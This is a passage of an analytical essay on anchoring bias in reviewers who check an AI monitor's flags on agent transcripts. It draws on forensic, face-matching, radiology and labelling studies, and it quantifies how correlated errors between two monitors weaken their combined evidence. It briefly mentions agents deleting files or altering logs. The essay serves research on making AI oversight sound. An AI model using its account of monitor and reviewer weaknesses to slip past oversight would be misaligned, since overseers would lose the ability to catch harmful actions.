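Verification, in which a second fingerprint examiner checks the first one's conclusion, is the closest forensic equivalent of a reviewer opening a flagged episode. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen of them also received a worksheet and an official report, supposedly by an internationally known expert and from a real case. Another 12 received conclusions supposedly from an ordinary trained examiner, and the remaining 15 received only the prints.

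Knowing an earlier answer made the specialists more cautious. They gave fewer definite conclusions, and fewer wrong ones, than specialists who hadn't seen one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 86 medical students, the students tended to follow the earlier answer even when it was wrong. They made 46 errors, compared with 4 by the specialists who knew an earlier answer.

So if these specialists are typical, knowing that a colleague has found a match doesn't make experts more likely to confirm a false match, and may make them less likely to. But examiners may be more cautious in a study than in ordinary work, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest increase in false matches. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dusting for Fingerprints* reports a test in which 37 experts, given no biasing information, wrongly matched only 0.68% of very similar prints from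 different people. In Langenburg's experiment, the 28 specialists who saw an earlier answer gave 168 verdicts in total. Even if every pair had been a non-match, doubling an error rate of 0.68% would have added about one error.

### Guessing the expected answer

Examiners can often work out which answer somebody expects without hearing it. Larry Miller tested this in 1987 with 14 qualified hair examiners, in an experiment that the National Academies slides also describe. In half of the tests, an examiner compared a crime scene hair with a hair from one suspect, which was the usual practice. In the other half, the examiner compared a crime scene hair with hairs from five suspects. The crime scene hair never came from a suspect, but Miller chose suspects' hairs that weren't obviously different from it.

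The examiners wrongly declared a match in 30.4% of their responses when they saw one suspect's hair, which is the usual procedure, and in 3.8% when they saw five hairs. These figures directly measure false confirmation, which was eight times as common with one hair even though five offer more opportunities for a mistake. A hair from a single suspect implies that the police have some reason to suspect that person, and a reviewer who opens one flagged episode is in the same position as the examiner with one hair. But seeing five similar hairs also teaches an examiner how alike hairs from different people can look, so suggestion may not explain the whole gap. And because Miller included no true matches, we can't tell whether examiners who saw five hairs would also have missed more of them.

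Seeing a second print can influence an examiner even before they judge whether the two prints match. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim asked examiners whether crime scene prints were good enough to compare. Examiners were more inclined to say yes when they saw the crime scene print beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone, even if the crime scene print was highly unsuitable. Accepting a poor print as usable allows the examiner to go on to declare a wrong match.

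The order of a list can also reveal the expected answer. When examiners search a fingerprint database, a true match usually appears at the top of the computer's list. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) slipped 3,680 altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. They placed the matching print, where there was one, at or near the top or bottom of the list, regardless of similarity.

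The examiners' wrong matches came disproportionately from the top of the list, sometimes when the right print was further down. Position mattered most when they spent little time on a comparison. The similarity scores beside the prints had no effect. Favouring the top of the list is sensible in ordinary work, since the computer is usually right, but it makes examiners more likely to wrongly match an innocent person whom the computer ranks first, and their verdict then partly repeats the computer's ranking. Reviewers who start each week with the episodes that the monitor rated most severe could easily develop the same habit.

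### A DNA mixture and a witness who needed corroboration

Analysts have to use more judgment when a sample contains DNA from several people. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, studied a mixture from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had agreed to testify against other men in return for a lighter sentence, but state law required corroboration before a court could hear his testimony. The laboratory's analysts said they could not exclude one of the men he had named, which provided the corroboration.

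Dror and Hampikian gave the same DNA data to 17 analysts at an accredited laboratory who knew nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

This wasn't a randomised experiment, so it can't establish that the testimony swayed the original analysts. It compares 17 people with the handful who worked on one real case, and those few may have differed from the 17 in other ways. Analysts of DNA mixtures also disagree a great deal when nobody gives them any background. Dror and Hampikian cite work by Butler, of the US standards agency NIST, who sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories' estimates of the chance that a random person would fit the mixture ranged from about 1 in 430,000 to less than 1 in a quadrillion. Nobody knows for certain whether the man in Georgia had contributed to the sample,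 so we can't tell from the study which analysts were wrong.

Georgia requires corroboration of an accomplice's testimony because an accomplice may lie to get a lighter sentence. If his story influenced how examiners read the DNA, the DNA evidence was not independent of his testimony, and the rule did not protect anyone from a false accusation.

### Comparing faces after a search

Face comparison experiments use many more people and usually measure false matches. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper test with 12 pairs of similar-looking faces, and left out 33 who failed a check with celebrity faces. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite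 label for the other half, so the labels contained no information.

Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. Their 195 participants watched five-second security videos of a man in a corridor, then judged from memory whether a photograph showed the same man. Before some of the photographs, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional skill at recognising faces, had already said yes or no.

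| | Earlier answer: same | No earlier answer | Earlier answer: different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Howard and colleagues** | | | |
| Different people, wrongly matched | 25% | 19% | 17% |
| Same person, correctly matched | 72% | 70% | 66% |
| Likelihood ratio of a match | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| **Curley and colleagues** | | | |
| Different people, wrongly matched | 24.5% | 21.3% | 16.6% |
| Same person, correctly matched | 83.5% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
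| Likelihood ratio of a match | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The two experiments agree closely. An earlier "same" raised the false confirmation rate by three to six percentage points compared with no earlier answer, and by about eight compared with an earlier "different". (In Curley and colleagues' data, the three-point difference is small enough to be chance, but the eight-point one is not.)

Suppose 72 bad episodes and 500 harmless ones remain after filtering, as in the earlier example. Reviewers with the error rates of Howard's unlabelled group would confirm about 50 of the bad episodes and 95 of the harmless ones, so 35% of confirmed episodes would be bad. With the error rates of people who had seen a "same" label, they would confirm 52 and 125, and the share would fall to 29%. That loss is real but much smaller than in the earlier worked example, where the false confirmation rate rose from 5%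 to 50%. Most of the false confirmations here would occur even without a label. The researchers had used face recognition software to choose pairs that were hard to tell apart, and people who saw no label wrongly matched 19% of the different faces.

It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person. This is surprising, because 18% of the volunteers who answered a question about other people said they didn't trust them to identify a face, while only 8% said this about computers. Apparently, people can follow a label even when they distrust its source.

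Howard and colleagues found that the label changed how much resemblance people required before they said "same". A "same" label lowered this threshold, so people accepted more true matches and more false ones. They found no clear sign that the label made people worse at telling faces apart, as it might if it distracted them from the faces.

A small change of threshold can harm a strict examiner's record more than a volunteer's. If an examiner correctly matches 46% of true pairs and wrongly matches 0.1% of false ones, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 460. If the examiner's threshold then fell by the difference that Howard's team measured between the two labels, under the same bell-curve model of judgment, the examiner would correctly match about 55% and wrongly match about 0.2%. The false confirmation rate would double and the likelihood ratio would fall to about 270, although the examiner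 could still tell faces or prints apart just as well.

### Scores that changed the ratings but not the choices

Search software often gives each candidate a score instead of a verdict. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested how such scores affect people's judgments. They showed 149 American adults a surveillance image of a real criminal suspect beside photos, found online, of three presumably innocent lookalikes. They randomly assigned each lookalike a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. In a separate task with other faces, they gave each lookalike a random piece of biography instead. Participants rated each face's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7, then picked the culprit or answered "none of them".

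| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of those who picked someone | Share of all participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% | 26% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% | 23% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% | 25% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% | 29% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% | 15% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% | 13% |

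The last column gives the false confirmation rate for each face, since picking anybody was a mistake. About a quarter of the participants wrongly picked a face, whatever its score. But a criminal record more than doubled the rate compared with service in the Coast Guard.

The high scores did raise participants' ratings of how similar the faces were. The ratings alone would suggest that the scores had biased people's verdicts, but their choices showed no sign of influence. Only the choices affect the false confirmation rate, but the ratings matter if anyone later treats them as evidence. If a reviewer sees a monitor's severity score before rating an episode's severity from 1 to 7, and the company then combines the two numbers, it counts the monitor's score twice, even if the reviewer would have given the same yes or no without seeing it.

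The finding about choices is also uncertain, because only 110 people picked a face in the task with scores. The true share choosing the face with the top score could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 43%. In the ratings, the score of 98 always belonged to the first face on the page, so the order may explain part of the difference.

Stewart and Kukucka suggest that biographies changed people's choices when scores didn't because a story may be more persuasive than a number. If so, a monitor's written account of what an agent did wrong would sway reviewers more than the monitor's severity score. But all the men in the task with scores were white and all those in the task with biographies were black, while most participants were white. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and harder comparisons may leave more room for bias, so the experiment can't separate the effect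 of the biographies from the effect of race.

The man who was in prison at the time should have been the least likely choice, but the researchers suspect that many participants noticed that he had been in prison and missed the dates. Participants generally paid poor attention, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check of what they had seen.

### Would trained examiners do better?

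None of the face experiments tested professionals, and Langenburg's specialists were much harder to mislead than the medical students. Professional face examiners also tend to be more cautious than novices. Stewart and Kukucka answer that most people who run face searches have little training. According to a government report they cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed training in it, and untrained staff at seven US agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. This is a good answer for face searches, but it doesn't show how a well-trained reviewer would behave.

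They also cite an experiment at a mock crime scene in which the same biasing information affected experienced investigators and students equally. Curley and colleagues found that participants who did well on a standard test of face memory followed the supposed super-recogniser as much as anyone else. But only one of the 195 participants scored well enough to count as a super-recogniser, so this result doesn't show how the most skilled people would respond. Expertise seems to help in some tasks and not in others, and nobody has yet run this kind of test on people whose job is to review AI transcripts.

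According to the National Academies slides, examiners usually answer that their good faith and training let them resist such influences. But the examiners who reversed their own matches in the first experiment had been told to ignore the story. *Bias is persistent* reviews a wider literature in which people typically fail to correct for a biasing belief even when they know about it and want to avoid it. For example, a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people found that evidence jurors weren't supposed to consider still influenced their verdicts.

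A better defence is that background information can make examiners more accurate. The Open University's *CSI* argues that context can influence an examiner without causing a mistake, and that it is premature to remove context from forensic work while many of the studies are small, lack a control group or never measured accuracy. If the police are usually right about their suspects, an examiner who leans towards their view will be right more often too. But *Science, evidence, law, and justice* reports that the legal scholar William Thompson modelled the whole process from examiner to jury and found that a lower threshold for declaring a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

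Both sides could be correct about different cases. Leaning towards the earlier answer helps when that answer is usually right, as with the top print on an unaltered list, but hurts when it is usually wrong, as in the running example, where fewer than one in a hundred unfiltered flags is right. In both cases, the verdict adds less to the earlier answer than an independent verdict would.

### When the effect appears, and how large it is

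Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project (2019) reviewed 29 studies of bias in 14 forensic fields. Details about the suspect or the crime influenced examiners or trainees in 9 of the 11 studies that looked at this, and knowledge of an earlier decision influenced them in all 4 studies that looked at that. These counts don't show how large the influence was. Influence also doesn't always mean more false matches, since Langenburg's specialists were clearly influenced and made fewer errors.

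The results are more consistent about when the effect appears. Stewart and Kukucka list experiments in which background information swayed examiners more when fingerprints were difficult, bite marks were distorted or lie detector charts were inconclusive. A search or a monitor also picks out hard items, because it selects for resemblance. The experiments are therefore relevant to those items, although critics can fairly say that researchers choose hard items because easy ones would show no effect, and that the average laboratory case is easier. Stewart and Kukucka think their lookalikes were less similar to the suspects than those a real search would have found, so their experiment may understate the effect.

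When people without special training compare difficult faces, their false confirmation rate is around 20%, and a reasonable estimate is that an earlier "yes" adds a few percentage points. No comparable figure exists for experts. OSAC, which develops forensic standards in the United States, still lists this as a gap in fingerprint research in *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025) and cites Langenburg's experiment as the main earlier work.

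Digital forensics is the forensic work most like reading an AI transcript. Its examiners search the files and logs on seized devices for traces of what someone did. Criminal Legal News describes an experiment in which 53 of these examiners received the same evidence file and scenario but different background information. Stewart and Kukucka count digital forensics among the fields where background information has distorted examiners' judgments. Someone searching a long log has to decide where to look, what each entry means and when to stop, so an earlier answer can influence the verdict in more ways than it can in a comparison of two fingerprints.

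## Do people checking an AI system's answer judge for themselves?

People who review AI output usually see the AI's answer before they give their own. Researchers have tested how this affects reviewers' verdicts in text labelling, medical reading and face matching. The results range from almost no effect to near-total agreement with the AI, and in some studies the AI's answer made people more accurate.

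### Labels drawn towards the model

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 paid online annotators made over 7,000 annotations. In the main part of the experiment, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York City. They decided which of 20 themes each excerpt contained, such as mistrust of vaccines or a wish to get back to normal. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked, one as a plain list, one as a list marked as coming from AI, and one with the themes already highlighted among the possible answers.

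Without help, the annotators chose only 40% of the themes GPT-4 had suggested, while the groups that saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. Telling people the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 rose from 8% without help to 38% when the interface highlighted its answers. Anyone who didn't know about the suggestions could easily have mistaken this agreement for five people reaching the same conclusion separately.

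The annotators don't seem to have been careless. Those who saw suggestions worked no faster than the others, did about as well on comprehension questions, and felt more confident in their answers. Checking only for rushed or inattentive work would have revealed nothing wrong.

Many of these themes are open to interpretation, so we can't tell whether the labels got worse. An annotator who was unsure what a theme covered may have reasonably treated the suggestion as guidance. Schroeder and colleagues also acknowledge that experts might be harder to sway. But the suggestions changed the results substantially. The number of excerpts labelled as showing people who based their vaccination decisions on data, for instance, rose from 4 to 19.

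### Why the model's score rose

Researchers often use human labels as the answer key for grading a model, and a common grade is the F1 score, which combines the model's precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. Suppose a model gives a theme to 20 excerpts. People working alone give it to 10, including 5 of the model's 20. The model's precision is 5/20, or 0.25, its recall is 5/10, or 0.5, and its F1 is 0.33. Then suppose a second group of people sees the model's labels and accepts 10 of the 15 that the first group left out. The answer key now has 20 excerpts, 15 of which the model also chose. Precision, recall and F1 all rise to 0.75, although the model's labels have not changed.

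This grading is circular because the model's answers helped to produce the labels it is graded against. In the New York data, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels of people who hadn't seen its suggestions and 0.79 against the labels of people who had. For one theme, health education and support from community organisations, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. An AI company would make the same mistake if it showed reviewers its monitor's reasoning and then reported the share of flags they upheld as the monitor's precision.

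An answer key can favour an AI system even if the people who wrote it never saw that system's output. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI classifier trained on labels from a public collection. The classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against labels from the same collection. Accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a rise that could be due to chance, when the answers were scored against labels from a panel of one radiologist and two trainees who hadn't seen the collection's labels or the classifier's answers.

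The panel's members often disagreed at first, and they called 23 of the X-rays indeterminate, which left only 27 images for the second comparison. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the larger gain was false, but it does show that the apparent benefit of AI advice can depend on who decides the correct answers.

### When hiding the answer changed little

A much smaller labelling study found hardly any effect. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label Polish texts for 24 emotions and similar qualities, then had two annotators correct its answers on 40 texts. The annotators agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers hid the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers then went back to showing the answers.

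Two annotators are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and these two had already seen how the model tended to answer. Still, the result is plausible, because seeing the model's answer can't change much if people would mostly have given the same answer anyway. In New York, by contrast, GPT-4's suggestions often differed from what people chose by themselves. For AI monitoring, high average agreement is therefore weak evidence about false flags, where a good independent reviewer would disagree with the monitor.

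### Flags on product adverts

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes one company's system for checking AI-generated video adverts, which works much like AI monitoring. AI judges flag possible faults, such as a garbled label or the wrong logo, and reviewers accept or reject each flag. When reviewers could see the flags, a majority marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same 60 adverts without flags marked it wrong in 26% of scenes on average. One of these two had also reviewed the adverts with flags two weeks earlier, and marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes with flags and 19% without.

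Fatigue may explain some of the gap. Without flags, the same reviewer marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts but only 12% in the last 20, while the typical time per advert fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. But when reviews without flags took at least as long as a typical review with flags, reviewers still marked only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority who had seen flags on the same adverts.

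We don't know whether the extra marks were right, and Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the reviewers' acceptance of flags was over-trust. Reviewers accepted 75% of the flags on products, but in a separate test only 26 of 56 such flags (46%) were correct. The gap could reflect over-trust, but the adverts in the main review probably also had more faults, since the judge flagged 70% of scenes there and only 47% in the test. If the judge's error rates were the same in both, about 84% of its flags in the main review were correct, and reviewers may have accepted too few. The people who labelled the test scenes also worked without flags, so they may have missed faults.

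### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers can often find out who was right, because a biopsy or later check-up reveals whether a patient had the disease. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

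Those gaps include any help the correct suggestions gave, so they overstate the harm from wrong advice compared with no advice. The researchers also invented the suggestions and made three in ten of the later ones wrong, an error rate that a hospital would probably not accept from a real product. Experience may offer protection beyond this study, since *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also reports that young pathologists are the most vulnerable.

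When an AI system is more accurate, the overall rate of harm can understate how often its errors mislead people. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. Only 12 (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. But the AI was wrong in only 120 readings, so about 10% of its errors led to this harm. The 10% figure is more relevant to monitoring, where most flags may be wrong. In another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), errors from adopting wrong AI advice occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these errors more common but seemed to make them more severe.

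Wrong advice can also affect what doctors do without affecting what they record. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI. Stewart and Kukucka found roughly the opposite with face searches, where scores influenced people's ratings but not their choices. A company studying its reviewers should therefore look at both their ratings and their actions.

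### A second reader's likelihood ratio

Most of these studies mix false alarms with missed disease. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) separates them, and its design resembles the review of flagged episodes. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist, had marked anything suspicious. The table counts every reading of each breast.

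| | Breasts with cancer | Breasts without cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reader raised a flag | 316 | 394 |
| Second reader upheld it | 303 (96%) | 201 (51%) |
| First reader saw nothing suspicious | 52 | 998 |
| Second reader disagreed and raised a flag | 20 (38%) | 55 (6%) |

When the first reader had raised a flag, the second reader agreed for 96% of cancers and 51% of healthy breasts, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. Across all the readings, second readers called 88% of cancers and 18% of healthy breasts suspicious, which gives a ratio of 4.8. Multiplying the first reader's ratio by 4.8 would therefore overstate the combined evidence by a factor of about 2.5. The false confirmation rate of 51% is close to the 50% in the invented example of a reviewer who adds little to a flag.

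The second readers always saw the first reader's marks, so we can't tell how often they would have made the same mistakes without seeing those marks. Resemblance to cancer clearly affected their judgment, since they corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those about harmless masses. Their odds of correcting a wrong opinion were about twice as high if it came from the AI, so they didn't simply defer to it. They also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was a person or an AI (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%).

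### Reasons or evidence?

A monitor can give reviewers a verdict, an argument for it, or just the material it relied on. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind. People checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate, and different groups saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main results concern 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

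Without help, people correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Seeing the AI's verdict and reasoning raised their accuracy to about 85% on the sentences the AI got right, but made them significantly less accurate on those it got wrong. A group that saw only search results and quotations did better than the unaided group on the sentences the AI got right (79.3%) and no worse on those it got wrong (64.0%).

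The quotations also made people's agreement with the AI slightly stronger evidence that it was right. The researchers scored every answer as right or wrong, so when a person and the AI were both wrong about a sentence, they had usually given the same answer. Unaided people therefore agreed with the AI 71.3% of the time when it was right and about 38.5% of the time when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. With the quotations, the figures were 79.3% and 36%, a ratio of 2.2. People given the quotations saw only evidence the AI had selected, not its verdict.

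When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with people who had more experience of the task, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate than giving them no help. Professional reviewers of AI transcripts may likewise gain less from assistance than beginners do.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also compared explanations with source material and had similar results. People who saw a language model's explanation accepted more AI answers and caught fewer of the AI's errors. People who saw passages from the source document relied on the AI less, and sometimes too little. Both kinds of help made checking more efficient without reducing overall accuracy, so a company that measured only speed and average accuracy could miss these differences.

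### When advice makes a verdict worth more

As with background information in forensic work, AI advice can make people more accurate if it is usually right. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments whose plans they had registered in advance. In the first, 94 people judged whether each of 192 pairs of photographs showed the same man. They saw an AI system's answer for three quarters of the pairs and worked alone on the rest. The AI was right about 93% of the time, and people generally did better with its answers than without them.

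When the AI was wrong, people's accuracy fell below their unaided average. Only 14 face pairs came with wrong answers, and pairs that software gets wrong may also be harder for people, so the advice may not explain the whole drop. In the third experiment, adding a percentage for how similar the faces were made people more certain but no better at rejecting wrong answers. In all three experiments, people with AI help did no better on average than the AI alone, though some individuals did.

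*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger body of research, using AI agents to combine results from 420 papers. People with AI help outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone. AI explanations were associated with larger gains for people, which seems to contradict the fact-checking experiments. But if the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept the AI's answers can raise their average accuracy even if they catch fewer of its mistakes.

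If only the person's verdict will be used, better accuracy is a good reason to show them the AI's answer. But it may not make their verdict more useful to someone who also has the AI's answer. Suppose an AI system is right about 93% of face pairs and a person working alone is right about 85%, whether or not the faces match. A "match" from the AI then has a likelihood ratio of about 13, and one from the person about 5.7. If the person copies the AI every time, their accuracy rises to 93% and the likelihood ratio of their "match" rises to about 13. But anyone who already has the AI's answer learns nothing from the copy. An independent "match" from the person would have multiplied the odds by a further 5.7, assuming the two make unrelated errors.

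A company reviewing flagged episodes already has the monitor's answer. Showing that answer to reviewers makes their confirmation stronger evidence only if it raises the share of bad episodes they confirm by a larger factor than the share of harmless ones. The invented figures below apply this to the earlier queue of 72 bad and 500 harmless flagged episodes.

| | No advice | Advice that helps reviewers tell the flags apart | Advice that mostly encourages them to say yes |
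| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad episodes confirmed | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless episodes confirmed | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of a confirmation | 6 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Probability that a confirmed episode is bad | 46% | 52% | 39% |
| Number of bad episodes found | 43 | 65 | 65 |

In the middle column, correct confirmations rise by a factor of 1.5 and false ones by a factor of only 1.2. Each confirmation is therefore stronger evidence than an unaided one, even though the reviewer depends on the monitor's help. In the last column, false confirmations double, so each confirmation is weaker evidence than without help. The company might still prefer this advice to none because it finds 22 more bad episodes, as long as the company doesn't treat the confirmations as independent.

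The flag alone is unlikely to produce the middle column. Correct and false flags both mark an episode as looking bad, so the flag can't help a reviewer tell them apart, except perhaps by encouraging closer reading. Useful advice has to identify something that differs between the two, such as the command that deleted a file or the instruction that allowed it. In the face experiments by Howard's and Curley's teams, the label "same" gave people nothing like this to check and raised false matches by a larger factor than correct ones.

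### Reviewers of AI transcripts

No known study has measured how seeing a flag changes the rates at which reviewers confirm correct and false flags on AI agents' transcripts. The nearest evidence is *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 71 students tried to provoke failures in an AI shopping assistant. After each conversation, an AI detector read the transcript and proposed a type of failure and a severity level. It flagged 275 of 310 turns. The students recorded the same type of failure for 264 of these (96%) and the same severity for 222 (81%). They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged.

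That much agreement would be reassuring if the detector was nearly always right, but the researchers don't report how many of its flags were correct, and one student thought it "wanted to over report". The researchers also didn't run a version of the task that hid only the flags. Their comparison condition removed all the AI help, including the suggested attacks, so the students were judging different conversations. The students had also conducted the conversations themselves, unlike a company reviewer who opens an unfamiliar transcript.

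Other researchers have hidden an AI monitor's verdicts from the person checking them. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a monitor judged whether a nudge had influenced a model's answer in each of 120 samples of its reasoning. One person then judged the same samples blind and agreed with 30 of the monitor's 40 "yes" verdicts and 76 of its 80 "no" verdicts.

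Agreement with positive verdicts was therefore 75% when the person couldn't see them, compared with 96% among Park's students, who could. The gap is consistent with people following a flag they can see, but we can't use it to measure that effect because the two studies used different people, transcripts and questions.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses material more like the transcripts that AI companies review. One person checked 30 transcripts of AI agents without seeing the AI judges' verdicts or knowing which model was involved. In one disagreement with the judges, this reviewer had treated file edits as too minor to count, and the researchers decided that the reviewer had misread the rules. The researchers may well have been right, since the rules covered any edit. But they never showed the same transcripts to reviewers who could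 see the verdicts.

The closest estimate comes from the mammogram study, in which second readers upheld 51% of false flags. Those readers, however, were looking for one disease in a standard set of images. A reviewer of an agent's transcript also has to work out what the agent was supposed to do, so the monitor's account may influence the verdict more.

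## Which kinds of follow-up evidence add most?

The radiologists who upheld 51% of the first reader's false alarms were looking at the same images as that reader. Besides having somebody look again at a flagged episode, a company can run a second monitor, question the model, repeat the task, inspect the computers the agent worked on, or ask the people whose files it touched. The value of each check depends on how accurate it is and whether it tends to be wrong about the same episodes as the monitor.

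The filtered queue in the running example has 72 bad episodes and 500 harmless ones. We again assume that one in ten of the harmless episodes has a transcript that would mislead any reader. If a reviewer wrongly confirms those 50 but no other harmless episodes, and catches nine in ten of the bad ones, the confirmed episodes will include about 65 bad ones. About 56% of confirmed episodes are then bad, and a second reading of the transcripts wouldn't raise that share.

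Suppose the company instead asks the owners of the affected files whether the agent had permission. Some owners forget, so they wrongly deny giving permission in one in ten of the harmless cases and wrongly remember giving it in one in twenty of the bad ones. That leaves about 62 bad episodes and 5 harmless ones, and the probability rises to about 92%. Forgetful owners are more useful here than a careful second reader because their mistakes don't depend on what the transcript leaves out.

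| Follow-up evidence | Errors it shares with the monitor | Errors it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second reading of the same transcript | Missing or false entries; harmless episodes that look bad | The monitor's misreadings |
| A second monitor | The same, plus any habits of judgment the two models have in common | Mistakes peculiar to the first monitor |
| The model's written reasoning | All of them, if the monitor has already read it | Wrong guesses about why the agent acted |
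| The model's answers when questioned | Anything false in the transcript, if the model answers from it | Omissions, if someone can check the answer |
| A re-run of the task | Misreadings, if the same monitor judges the re-runs | Wrong assumptions about how the model usually behaves |
| System logs and changed files | Ignorance of who gave permission; false entries, if the agent could alter the logs | Actions missing from the transcript, or recorded there but never carried out |
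| Reports from people affected | Few, if they noticed the problem before hearing about the flag | Permission given elsewhere; damage the transcript doesn't show |

The value of a second reading also depends on what else the reader can consult. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes AI scanners the team built to search transcripts for faults in the standard tests of AI agents, such as a task that lets the agent see the answer. Their human reviewers could also look at a test's code and search the web. The team judged transcript scanners a poor fit for faults that can be found only by comparing the state of an outside system before and after the task.

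When Mohl and colleagues evaluated the finished scanners on 742 transcripts, the reviewers could see the scanners' output. People readily defer to AI verdicts, so the reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been if they hadn't seen the output. But the output also helped them find some faults that were difficult or impossible to find unaided.

### Two monitors that flag the same episode

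A second monitor is cheap, and it seems natural to trust a flag more when two systems raise it. Gorbett and colleagues give the exact formula for how often two judges make the same mistake. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmless episodes that each monitor flags, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

share that both flag = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation, ρ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the monitors always make the same ones. When each monitor flags 1% of harmless episodes, the first term is 0.01% and the second is ρ × 0.99%. The share of harmless episodes that both monitors flag is therefore 0.01% if the errors are independent and about 0.31%, some 31 times as high, if the correlation is 0.3.

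The table applies this to the million episodes in the running example. Each monitor catches 90 of the 100 bad episodes, and their misses are independent, so 81 of the bad episodes are flagged by both.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless episodes that both flag | 100 | about 3,070 |
| Likelihood ratio of the second flag | 90 | about 2.9 |
| Probability that an episode flagged by both is bad | 45% | 2.6% |

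A correlation of 0.3 between two monitors' errors removes nearly all the value of the second flag. When errors are rare, independent monitors would almost never misjudge the same episode, so even a weak tendency to err together accounts for most of the episodes that both get wrong.

### How often do different models make the same mistakes?

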